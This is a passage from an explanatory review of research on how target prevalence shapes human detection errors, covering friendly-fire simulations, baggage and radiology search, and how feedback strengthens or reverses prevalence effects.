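| Digits | 89% | 55% | under 1% | 324 ms |

Participants shot 33% of friends when 89% of the people in the doorway were foes, and almost none when most were friends. Each participant saw about 20 friends in the 89% condition, so the 33% represents about 85 shootings across the group. The experiment had no 50% condition, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from raising the share of foes above half.

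A further experiment, reported in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014), did include an even mix. Students moved through the rooms on one floor of a building, where nine research assistants were waiting. Assistants wearing hats were foes. The share of foes was 11%, 50% or 89%, and each student experienced all three. Students shot more friends when foes were more common, but nearly all of the increase came between 50% and 89%.

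Only eight students took part, and the team excluded one as an extreme outlier. Each condition had 36 encounters, so in the 89% condition each student met about four friends, and the seven students together met about 28. Shooting one more friend would raise a student's false alarm rate by 25 percentage points. The difference between conditions was statistically significant, but the data are too sparse to establish the shape of the relationship. An ideal observer would also produce a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. With a d' of 3 and equal payoffs, this observer would shoot 1% of friends when 11% of encounters were foes, 7% when 50% were, and 21% when 89% were.

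*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with the same designs, with 7 and 13 participants. These appear to be the same data published as a journal article, so they should not count as a replication. The evidence that the share of foes affects shootings of friends in these simulations comes from about 20 people in total, none of them soldiers.

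Soldiers do train on drills in which most items are targets. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) tested US Army soldiers from 45 squads on a drill with 25 "shoot" trials and 5 "do not shoot" trials, a target prevalence of 83%. Life-size images of people appeared for one second each, and soldiers had to fire at those who pointed a weapon but not at those who had none. Soldiers who were more accurate on the SART also did better on the drill, which suggests that the laboratory task measures something relevant to shooting, at least among trained people. But every soldier had the same mix of trials, so the drill can't show whether a different prevalence would have changed their errors. With only five "do not shoot" trials, it also measures each soldier's restraint only coarsely.

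### Failing to stop, or asking for too little evidence?

When most people in view are foes, two kinds of false alarm become more common. A person may shoot a friend because they need less evidence to judge someone a foe (a liberal criterion). They may also recognise the friend only after starting to pull the trigger, and be unable to stop (a failure of response inhibition).

The doorway results look more like a failure to stop. The caps were easy to read, since participants shot only 1% of friends when foes were rare. If they had merely lowered their criterion enough to shoot 33% of friends when foes were common, they should have missed almost no foes, but they still missed about 1%. Taken at face value, the published rates imply that d' fell from about 4.7 to 2.8, although the caps were the same. Firing before taking in the cap could explain this drop. The evidence is not conclusive, because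 occasional lapses could keep the miss rate at 1% whatever the criterion. But participants who fired faster also shot more friends (the correlation was −0.64), which also suggests that they were firing too quickly.

People also tend to know when they make this kind of error. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants were aware of 99.1% of their wrong presses in the SART. Someone with a liberal criterion would have less reason to notice an error, because the evidence seemed good enough when they responded.

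Inattention is another possible cause. In *Two Types of Action Error*, O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity and found that wrong responses in a go/no-go task can come from either lapses of attention or failures of inhibition. In the robot experiment, however, students reported thinking more about the task as "go" trials became more common, and how much their minds wandered did not reliably change. Wilson and colleagues favour an account in which people switch between two strategies, checking what a stimulus is before they respond or responding as soon as anything appears. When 95% of trials are "go", skipping the check saves time on nearly all of them.

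This account blurs the distinction somewhat, because skipping the check amounts to accepting less evidence in exchange for speed. The two problems still differ in how much extra time helps. *A methodological note on evaluating performance in a sustained-attention-to-response task* reports that delaying responses until roughly 800 milliseconds after the stimulus substantially reduced wrong presses. In other work, making people move a mouse pointer to the stimulus before clicking had a similar effect. A delay gives people time to cancel a response they already know is wrong, but it does much less for an observer who has looked carefully at an ambiguous image and still says "target" too readily. That observer needs a reason to demand more evidence, such as a larger penalty for false alarms.

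Delay is dangerous in a gunfight. The research assistants in the room-clearing experiment fired after one second, and the images in the Army drill disappeared after one second, so waiting 800 milliseconds would use up most of the time available. Training might be an alternative. *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Adam Biggs and colleagues in which people tended to shoot fewer simulated civilians after practising response inhibition. Practising visual search made no difference. One would expect this result if the shooters could already see who was a civilian but had trouble holding their fire.

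In *Friendly fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, a doctoral thesis covering six experiments, Wilson (2015) concludes that making a response physically easier, as automated weapons often do, may cause people to fail to withhold it more often. Stress also appeared to make responses harder to withhold.

However, results from button-pressing do not always carry over to shooting. In *Real life does not always get in the way*, Edgar (2020) contrasts two studies of people given extra mental work. In the SART, a verbal memory task increased wrong presses. In a shooting study by Munnik and colleagues, the extra work did not change friendly fire but made people worse at hitting the targets they were supposed to shoot.

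### When more targets did not bring more false alarms

Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, studied monitoring, where there are no separate trials and the observer watches a changing scene, as a lifeguard does. Participants watched 35 discs that kept changing colour and pressed the spacebar whenever one turned a particular green, which lasted two seconds. One 15-minute session contained 60 targets and another 10. Among the 41 people analysed, misses were more common and responses slower when targets were rare, as in ordinary search. But false alarms did not differ between the sessions, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by nearly four to one.

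Their next experiment had two kinds of target, a green bar and a vertical bar, with one appearing six times as often as the other. Again, people missed more of whichever kind was rarer, and the relative frequency of the targets had no reliable effect on false alarms.

This is a real exception to the usual pattern, but a poor test of what happens when most items are targets. Even in the busier session of the first experiment, a target appeared only once every 15 seconds on average, so there was nothing to report more than 80% of the time. The task also made false alarms unlikely, because Chan and Chan kept every non-target colour clearly different from the target green to avoid ambiguity. In the experiment with bars, the average number of false alarms ranged from about two to five across groups and conditions. When false alarms are so rare, a more liberal criterion may not visibly change their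 number. A fair test would need non-targets that resemble targets, and targets that are on the screen most of the time.

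## What changes in the observer when prevalence changes?

The measures d' and c describe a person's answers to whole displays, such as a suitcase that may hold 20 objects. A screener who lets a knife through may have overlooked it, looked at it and taken it for a comb, or recognised it just after pressing the wrong key. Each of these errors counts as a miss and raises c. To tell them apart, researchers record response times and eye movements, and change the task so that one of the causes can't occur.

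### Two thresholds instead of one

In Wolfe and Van Wert's model, observers demand more evidence from each item and give up sooner when targets are rare. They describe a search as a series of decisions. The observer picks an item and compares it with a decision criterion. If the item looks enough like a target, the observer answers "target" and the search ends. Otherwise the observer rejects it and either picks another item or gives up. Pressure to give up builds as the search goes on, and the observer answers "no target" when it reaches the quitting threshold.

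When Wolfe and Van Wert made targets very common, only the "no target" answers changed speed. If prevalence changed only a general readiness to say "target", "target" answers should also have become faster as "no target" answers slowed. Two thresholds can explain the result, because observers answer "target" when they happen to reach the target, but answer "no target" only when they give up searching.

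Response times from a later study fit a single bias even less well. In Peltier and Becker's (2017) *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, students looked for a T among 24 similar shapes. As prevalence rose from 10% to 90%, the average time for correct "target" answers rose from 4.1 to 5.5 seconds, and the average for correct "no target" answers rose from 5.4 to 8.7 seconds. A single bias cannot slow both answers. Under the two-threshold model, an observer who gives up later also finds targets that take longer to reach, which raises the average time for "target" answers. In some other searches, people reported common targets faster, so "target" response times are a less dependable sign than "no target" response times.

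A calculation with invented numbers shows how two changes can look like one. Each display has 20 items and at most one target. The observer inspects some of the items at random and answers "target" if any of them meets the criterion. Under a lenient criterion, 97% of targets and 1% of non-targets meet it. Under a strict one, 87% and 0.1% do. The observer can distinguish a single target from a single non-target equally well in both cases.

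| Items inspected | Criterion for each item | Targets missed | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | Lenient | 7% | 17% | 2.45 | −0.29 |
| 14 of 20 | Lenient | 28% | 13% | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| 19 of 20 | Strict | 17% | 2% | 3.02 | 0.57 |
| 14 of 20 | Strict | 39% | 1% | 2.49 | 0.96 |

Giving up early lowers the d' calculated from the answers, because the observer has seen less of each display. A strict criterion raises it by reducing the risk of a false alarm on each item, which adds up over 19 items. Here the two effects almost cancel, so d' barely changes while c rises by about 1.2, as if one overall criterion had moved. With other numbers, the effects would cancel less completely. Still, the stable d' that Caruso and colleagues found across many studies does not prove that people search as thoroughly when targets are rare as when they are common.

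Observers look at fewer items when targets are rarer. When Peltier and Becker let students search for as long as they liked, the students looked at an average of 12.9 different items at 90% prevalence, 9.6 at 50% and 7.3 at 10%. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker in which observers had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses at 10% prevalence. People also fail to look at some targets when targets are common, so we would need the same breakdown at a higher prevalence to say how much of the increase in misses comes from quitting early.

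The quitting threshold depends on how quickly people find targets as well as how rare targets are. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters used an eye tracker to add a target to the display partway through a search without the observer noticing. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in an experiment without this manipulation. They also looked at fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. People seem to learn how long a successful search usually takes and quit accordingly.

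If early quitting contributes to the low-prevalence effect, the effect should shrink when people cannot answer "no target." *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults in each, in which participants picked the item most similar to the target on every trial, even when no target was present. The low-prevalence effect shrank greatly. This fits the quitting account, but the instruction also leads people to compare items with one another instead of judging each against a criterion.

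### Hasty key presses

People who have pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times may press it again just before they notice a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with twenty young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial. Nobody received feedback.

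| Prevalence | Missed, no correction possible | Missed at first, correction possible | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. The group without the correction key answered about 230 milliseconds faster in the trials leading up to a miss than in those leading up to a hit. They slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong. From these results, Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people notice many rare targets but answer too quickly, and that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves.

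The second conclusion is too strong. Even after corrections, the miss rate was 2.5 times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 targets at 2% prevalence. The first conclusion is better supported, since corrections removed more than 60% of the misses at 2%.

In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe offered observers the same kind of correction in harder searches of simulated baggage, and the effect of rarity remained. Slowing people down did not remove it either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists "speeding tickets" for quick answers among the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried without success in 2007. Fleck and Mitroff replied that monitoring one's own speed is a second task, that people might just have started searching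 later, and that the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit.

Melina Kunar, Anina Rich and Wolfe controlled the pace differently in 2010. They showed half of the items immediately and added the rest a second later, so observers did not have to monitor their own speed. Observers did not get better at detecting rare targets, whether the two halves occupied separate areas or the same one.

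The results on correction are compatible if the ability to correct a miss depends on how easy the target is to recognise. A hammer among toys is unmistakable, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of displays. They could easily have recognised the target just after pressing the key. A screener who never looked at the knife in a crowded bag, or who took it for something harmless, would not know there was a mistake to correct.

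### Looking at a target without recognising it

People can also look at a rare target and fail to report it. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) tested observers in ordinary search, while tracking their eye movements, and in rapid streams of pictures that advanced automatically, so observers could not end the search early. Observers looked for two kinds of target, one rarer than the other, so overall prevalence stayed the same and could not make "no target" a habit. They still missed more of the rarer kind in the streams, and in ordinary search they sometimes looked straight at a rare target without reporting it.

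Where people look doesn't show whether they failed to see the target or saw it and wanted more evidence, so the word "perception" in the title may be too strong. How long they look is more informative. According to Becker and colleagues, observers in the 2016 eye-tracking study spent less time on non-targets and more time on targets when targets were rare. This would be expected if observers began each inspection leaning towards "not a target", because they would dismiss non-targets quickly and need longer to accept a target.

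Jeremy Wolfe, Anna Kosovicheva and Benjamin Wolfe proposed another mechanism in 2022, a timer that limits how long the observer spends on each item. If the timer runs faster when targets are rare, some targets will not reach awareness before the observer moves on. A faster timer would explain the shorter looks at non-targets, but it would not as easily explain the longer looks at targets.

### Guessing from the odds

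People sometimes answer "target" when they haven't found one. In *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search*, observers looked for an X among other letters and could either click on it or press a button to report that it was present. Clicking earned bonus points, so anyone who had seen the X had good reason to click. Yet observers often pressed the button, and did so more when 96% of displays contained an X than when 50% did. Wolfe and Van Wert's model doesn't allow for such answers. In their model, a search that ends without finding a target always produces the answer "no target", so every false alarm must come from mistaking some item for a target.

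Peltier and Becker measured how this guessing depends on what people have already looked at. On two thirds of the trials, the display vanished after the students' eyes had come to rest five or ten times, and they then had to answer. On the other trials, they searched for as long as they liked. The table gives the students' false alarm rates.

| Prevalence | After 5 eye fixations | After 10 eye fixations | Unlimited |
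|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% | 6% |
| 90% | 68% | 61% | 23% |

False alarms became less common as people inspected more items. If they came only from misjudged items, they should have become more common, since each inspection is another chance for error. The bottom row is imprecise, however, because each block contained 27 displays with targets. At 90% prevalence, that leaves only three displays without targets per student, or about one for each of the three rates.

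Peltier and Becker describe the guesses as close to ideal, with a slight lean towards "no target". Their benchmark is the prevalence multiplied by the share of items that the student had not looked at. For 90% prevalence and about 3 of 24 items, it gives 78%. That figure understates the odds, because it is the chance, before the search begins, that a target is present and will escape the first three looks. What the student needs is the chance that a target is present given that those looks found nothing. With prevalence p and k of n items inspected, this is

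p(1 − k/n) / (1 − pk/n)

which comes to 89%. Moreover, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should then answer "target" every time, and not on 89% of trials. So the students were a good deal more reluctant to guess than the odds warranted, like the observers in other tasks who shift their criterion too little.

The same reluctance appeared when the students ended the search themselves. At 90% prevalence, they missed 18% of the targets and correctly rejected 72% of the empty displays. In 1,000 displays at that prevalence, they would answer "no target" about 231 times, and 159 of those answers would be wrong. Counting false alarms, they would make about 187 errors, compared with 100 for someone who always answered "target".

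Guessing may also explain why more frequent targets did not increase false alarms when people watched a continuously changing display. Chan and Chan suggest that people guess that a particular trial has a target because most trials do. An observer who is waiting for something to appear never has to decide whether a trial has a target, so they don't need to guess. In the field, people may also guess about areas that nobody can see. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, point out that most prevalence experiments show everything in full view, whereas real threats may be partly hidden.

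### When the display never ends

Continuous monitoring is also a problem for the quitting account. A sonar operator or a guard watching live video has no trial to end early. If early quitting causes most misses of rare targets, the low-prevalence effect should largely disappear in such tasks.

In an online study by Becker and colleagues, 193 people looked for a T or an L among similar shapes. Some saw still displays that changed every six seconds. Others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with a new one entering as each one left. People found 48% of the targets when 40% of the six-second periods contained one, and 44% when 10% did. The gap was about the same for still and moving displays. In a second experiment, everyone looked for both letters, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. People found the rarer letter about five percentage points less often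 in both kinds of display.

To explain this, Becker and colleagues use an older model of search by Marvin Chun and Wolfe. In that model, every item in view initially receives some activation, with more going to items that stand out or resemble the target. Only items above an activation threshold get a closer look. If rarity raises this threshold, fewer items qualify. In a still picture, the higher threshold causes early quitting because the observer runs out of candidates sooner and answers "no target". In a moving display, the observer doesn't decide when to stop searching, but targets with low activation drift past without getting a closer look.

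Unlike the quitting threshold alone, this account covers both the moving and the still displays. But Becker and colleagues inferred the activation threshold from the pattern of misses and did not track eye movements, so some people may have "quit" the moving display by looking away. The comparison between displays is also weaker evidence than it seems. A five-point gap is small for this literature, and it is hard to detect whether an effect that small differs between two conditions. The still displays also stayed on the screen for the full six seconds even when people responded sooner, so answering early saved no time. That may have weakened the effect of quitting in the condition where it was expected to be strong.

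People also searched moving displays differently. They reported most of the moving targets when the targets were near the upper centre of the screen, which suggests that they kept their eyes on one region and waited for items to drift into it. In still displays, they found targets over a much wider area.

### How evidence builds up

Unlike these accounts, the diffusion model describes what happens during the second or so in which a person judges a single item. *What cognitive processes drive response biases?* (Leite and Ratcliff, 2011) explains and tests the model. Evidence about the item accumulates, with random fluctuations, from a starting point between two boundaries. The person answers "target" when the evidence reaches one boundary and "no target" when it reaches the other. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of this accumulation, and clearer images increase the speed.

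Prevalence could bias this process in two ways. It could move the starting point closer to the more likely answer, so that less evidence is needed to reach it. Or it could bias how the person reads the evidence, so that every moment of looking counts a little more towards that answer. In signal detection theory both may appear as a shift in c, but response times can distinguish them. Moving the starting point shortens even the fastest responses, while biased reading of the evidence hardly affects those because its effect has had little time to build up.

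For an ideal observer who weighs both errors equally, prevalence belongs in the starting point. If p is the prevalence, v the drift rate and s the size of the random fluctuations, the ideal shift towards "target" is

ln[p / (1 − p)] × s² / 2v

The logarithm of the odds appears here as it does in the formula for the ideal criterion. At 10% prevalence, an observer who answers as soon as they are 90% sure starts on the "no target" boundary and can answer without looking, because they are already 90% sure that there is no target. At 90% prevalence, they start on the "target" boundary. In the SART, where most digits call for a press, such an observer would need almost no evidence to press. This would produce the fast presses that people make and quickly regret in that task, even if they saw the digits just as well.

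Leite and Ratcliff asked 18 people to judge whether a grid held a low or a high number of asterisks. Making one kind of grid more common mainly shifted people's starting point, so frequency seemed to act before the evidence arrived. Paying more for one answer had a similar but weaker effect. Changing the number that separated "low" from "high" instead biased how people read the evidence.

Other experiments only partly support this. In *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues*, 54 people saw cues indicating how likely a target was, and the starting point moved further when a cue favoured a target more strongly. But in *Computational and neural signatures of pre and post-sensory expectation bias*, a model in which expectations changed both the starting point and the drift rate fitted better than models with either change alone,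 even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Both experiments used cues before each trial, which may not work in the same way as target frequency learned from experience.

The distinction affects how much it helps to wait for more evidence before answering. Waiting largely overcomes a head start, because the head start is a fixed amount. It does much less to correct a biased reading, which adds to the error for as long as the person keeps looking.

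### Cluttered images and single objects

All of these causes can contribute when a crowded image stays on the screen, but how much each contributes depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag, so they may make some hasty presses. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray scan, so hasty presses can't explain much of what they miss, but incomplete search can. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists had never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. That is well below the 76% for students looking for a T, so a larger share of radiologists' misses probably comes from misjudging things they did look at.

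When people judge a single object, such as a blood cell, a face on an identity card or a track on a radar screen, there is no unsearched area that might hold a target. The quitting threshold therefore affects little beyond how long they study the object. The remaining sources of prevalence effects are a stricter or looser criterion, which the diffusion model describes as a starting point closer to one response or a bias in how the evidence is read, and hasty responses when people have to act fast. These are enough to produce large effects, as in the errors of the students who classified blood cells one at a time.

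The same radar operator may have to scan the whole screen for new contacts and also judge whether one highlighted track is hostile. The activation account fits the scanning job best, since the operator can miss a contact by never looking at it. The operator cannot miss a highlighted track in that way. Miss rates from baggage searches are a poor guide to the judging job, because many of those misses may be of items the observer never looked at.

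## Why does withholding feedback weaken or reverse the effect?

When people judge one object at a time, making targets rarer can also have the opposite effect and lead them to call more ambiguous items targets. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018) found this in seven experiments with Harvard students and named it prevalence-induced concept change.

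In the first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and said whether each one was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the bluer half of the range, while for the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. The group with a constant share judged each shade the same way at the end as at the start, but the other group began to call dots "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue".

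Levari and colleagues tried several ways to remove the shift. It persisted when they warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell suddenly. It also persisted when they asked students to judge consistently and offered $10 bonuses to the five most consistent, although the coefficients of their statistical model imply that the shift was about 30% smaller with the bonus than without the instruction. When the share of blue dots instead rose from 6% to 50%, students called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

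More complex judgements shifted in the same way. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of a series of computer-generated faces, students called more of the ambiguous faces threats. As unethical research proposals fell from a third to about 4% of the total, students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

These questions have no objectively correct answers, so Levari and colleagues did not calculate d' or c. A student who calls a bluish-purple dot "blue" is not wrong in the way that a screener who mistakes a hairdryer for a pistol is.

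### The same people with and without feedback

A team that included both Levari and Jeremy Wolfe suspected that feedback explained the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge dots from the same range of colours, 600 with feedback on each trial and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell unannounced from 50% to 10% after the first 200 trials. The team counted the bluer half of the range as "blue", which let them give feedback and calculate d' and c.

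When blue dots were rare, the 51 people in the analysis became more conservative with feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more liberal without it. Their d' was largely unchanged in both conditions. The two shifts may differ in strength, since in a pilot experiment the conservative shift was about twice as large as the liberal one (1.2 standard deviations against 0.6). A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same pattern, except that people who had just done the feedback version did not shift in the version without feedback.

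Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can monitor. Everyone can notice roughly how often they answer "blue". When blue dots become rare, people give that answer less often, and those who do not know why may conclude that they have become too strict. People who get feedback can also monitor their errors. When most dots are not blue, most errors are false alarms, so these people become stricter.

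A calculation shows how strong these two pressures could be. At 50% prevalence, an observer with a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion answers "target" on half of trials and makes as many misses as false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the same observer with the same criterion answers "target" on only 23% of trials and makes nine false alarms for every miss. The table shows where the criterion would end up if the observer then pursued different aims.

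| Aim at 10% prevalence | c | Targets missed | Non-targets called targets | "Target" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old criterion | 0 | 16% | 16% | 23% |
| Answer "target" half the time again | −0.87 | 3% | 45% | 50% |
| Make misses and false alarms equally common | 0.72 | 39% | 4% | 10% |
| Make as few errors as possible | 1.10 | 54% | 2% | 6% |

Balancing the two kinds of error moves the criterion only about two thirds of the way to the ideal, which might be one reason observers who get feedback still tend to adjust too little. But Lyu and colleagues did not measure what people were monitoring, so their account rests mainly on the directions of the shifts.

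### Does the effect reverse in search tasks?

In most search tasks, removing feedback makes the conservative shift smaller but does not reverse it. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave trial-level feedback than in studies that gave none (b = −0.969, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). If all 62 comparisons in their meta-analysis count equally, the average shift is roughly −1.5 without feedback and −2.4 with it, so people who search without feedback still become much more conservative when targets are rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who got no feedback also missed a larger share of tools when the tools were rare.

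The estimate for feedback is imprecise, since the interval runs from almost no difference to nearly two standard deviations. The studies also differed in ways other than feedback. Two simulated baggage experiments, published in 2007 and 2009, allow a closer comparison because they used very similar methods. The prevalence effect was larger in the 2007 experiment, which gave feedback after each trial.

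Caruso and colleagues found no sign that showing people a summary of their performance after each block enlarges the shift (b = 0.14, interval −0.27 to 0.55), and they suggest that feedback may have to be immediate to do so. However, all six estimates for block-level feedback came from one publication, *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (2024), so they could reflect something peculiar to its tasks. People in both of its experiments still missed rarer targets more often.

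Direct comparisons show a similar pattern. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed online experiments in which drivers watched a third of a second of road video and said whether it showed a hazard that required an immediate response. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. Other drivers had rated how hazardous each clip was, from 0 to 1, and Song and Wolfe used these ratings to calculate how hazardous a clip had to be for viewers to report it half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with feedback on every answer and by 0.13 with none. The smaller shift was also statistically significant, although Caruso and colleagues describe the low-prevalence effect in this work as emerging only with feedback. Each experiment had only 16 drivers, so the exact sizes of the shifts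 are uncertain.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. The share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20% without warning. With feedback after each trial, both groups became more conservative, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group shifted reliably. Among novices who started without feedback, the criterion c went from 0.04 to −0.09. That change could easily be chance, and it is far short of the −0.87 in the table that would restore "target" to half of all answers. Only nine professionals started without feedback, too few to rule out a modest shift in either direction. Neither group got better at telling the cells apart with feedback, so they seem to have learned from it how common the cancerous cells were,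 but little about what they looked like.

Matching tasks give mixed results on whether the effect reverses. When people check whether two photographs show the same person, the rare target is usually a mismatch, such as a borrowed passport. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review three such studies in which people received neither feedback nor the base rate. When mismatches were rare, Davis and colleagues found a liberal shift, Papesh and colleagues found a small one, and Weatherford and colleagues found no significant change. Professional fingerprint examiners showed a clear low-prevalence effect with feedback and no shift without it.

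The strongest sign of a reversal in visual search comes from a conference abstract. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, 106 people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Without it, 98 others missed about the same share at both prevalences but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox, who also worked on the meta-analysis, considers this consistent with concept change, but a looser criterion should have reduced misses as well. More false alarms with the same miss rate imply a lower d', so people may have guessed more or searched less carefully.

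One possible explanation for these differences is that some targets, such as the letter T, are more clearly defined than others, such as blue, which has no exact boundary. People who are sure of their answers can tell that targets have become rare and have no reason to suspect that they are being too strict. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that no study has tested this explanation systematically, and Cox's false alarms fit it poorly because a T is easy to define.

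### Comparing each item with recent ones

In 2022, Levari proposed another explanation for concept change, based on the psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among those values.

Suppose that position and rank count equally towards judged blueness, and that colours run from 0 (most purple) to 1 (most blue). When half of the dots are blue, a dot at 0.5 is bluer than half of them, so its judged blueness is 0.5. When only 6% are blue, the same dot is bluer than 94% of them, and its judged blueness rises to (0.5 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72. A dot at about 0.35 now has a judged blueness of 0.5, so if people call everything above that value "blue", the boundary has moved well into the purple half.

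Range-frequency theory also predicts that making some of the remaining blue dots even bluer would prevent the shift, because an ambiguous dot would then sit lower in the range, offsetting its higher rank. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that Levari widened the range of the rarer category in this way and that the effect shrank or disappeared. At least for colours, this result favours range-frequency theory over the idea that people monitor their answers. Making the bluest dots bluer should hardly change how often people answer "blue", so people who monitored only their answers should still have shifted.

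The size of the colour shift may not be enough to identify its cause. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), a conference abstract, reports two experiments in which range-frequency theory and a rival theory both predicted the shift's size and time course. People also rated the similarity of colours differently when 90% of the colours came from one category, even though they did not have to name any of them. This suggests that changing the mix of colours people see can affect more than their choice of answer.

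Range-frequency theory does not by itself explain what feedback does. Feedback could give people a fixed boundary to learn, so that they rely less on comparisons with recent items. It also rewards a bias towards the common category. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on labelled examples in which one category became rare. In a test with the same imbalance, the network correctly classified only 61% of the rare items but nearly all of the common ones. It was trained to minimise errors using correct labels, much like a person who gets feedback on each trial.

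### Knowing the odds without feedback

People can become more conservative without feedback if they know that targets are rare. In the blood-cell experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students got no feedback after practice but were told the prevalence, and they missed more cancerous cells when these were rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used the same kind of cells but withheld both the prevalence and the feedback, and found no reliable shift. These were separate studies, but together they suggest that knowing the prevalence can have much the same effect as feedback.

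Littlefair and colleagues showed three groups of radiologists the same chest X-rays but told each group something different about how common abnormalities were. According to Lyu and colleagues' review, the resulting expectations affected how often the radiologists flagged normal images but did not significantly change how many abnormalities they found.

Stating the target prevalence on an instruction screen can shift participants' criterion, which complicates Caruso and colleagues' suggestion that the low-prevalence effect comes from implicit learning, which delayed feedback disrupts. Such learning may contribute when participants aren't told the prevalence.

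Levari and colleagues' warning is harder to reconcile with these results. They told students that blue dots would become less common, and the students still called more dots blue. The warning gave no figure, which may have made it easier to ignore. Knowing the odds should also help more when people are unsure of a fact than when they are unsure where a category ends. The rarity of cancerous cells is evidence that an ambiguous cell is not cancerous, but the rarity of blue dots is no evidence either way for someone who sees a dot's colour perfectly well and is unsure only whether to call it "blue".

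### When the truth arrives late, selectively or never

Few jobs provide feedback after every decision. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies that do may overstate the low-prevalence effect in many workplaces. Their conclusion is most plausible where people do not know the prevalence or do not notice it changing. It is less reassuring for mammography, where a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. Radiologists already know that cancer is rare, and those Evans and colleagues studied still missed many detectable cancers in the clinic.

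Late feedback may be a bigger problem when prevalence changes. A doctor who moves from an emergency department to a workplace clinic will see far less disease. The blood-cell results suggest that the doctor may not adjust without prompt feedback or being told the new prevalence. Keeping the old criterion does harm only if it doesn't suit the new patients.

In other jobs, people learn about only some of their errors. An airport screener who flags a bag soon learns whether the search found anything, but usually doesn't learn about a weapon in a bag that went through. The screener with a neutral criterion at 2% prevalence, who makes about 156 false alarms and 3 misses per 1,000 bags, would find out about all the false alarms and none of the misses. If people adjust to the errors they hear about, this should make screeners flag fewer bags, and they wouldn't learn about the extra misses that result.

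In one of Song and Wolfe's experiments, drivers got feedback only when they missed a hazard. Their threshold for reporting a hazard still rose by 0.23 when hazards were rare, although feedback about misses might be expected to make them more willing to report. This rise was closer to the 0.30 found with full feedback than to the rise with none, and with 16 drivers in each experiment, the difference between 0.23 and 0.30 could be chance. The drivers may have inferred from the scarcity of messages that hazards were rare. The result does not show what happens when people hear only about false alarms, and Lyu and colleagues describe the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback as unknown.

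A guard who decides whether strangers look threatening may never learn whether most of those decisions were right, and "threatening" has no sharp boundary. These conditions are close to those in the experiment with faces, so the guard may flag more harmless people as real threats become rarer. The dot experiment in which prevalence rose suggests that the guard would let more ambiguous people pass as threats become more common, which is the opposite of the usual high-prevalence effect. But that experiment used coloured dots and stopped at 50% prevalence, so it is weak evidence about places where most people are threats.

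## Does a habit learned at one prevalence persist at another?

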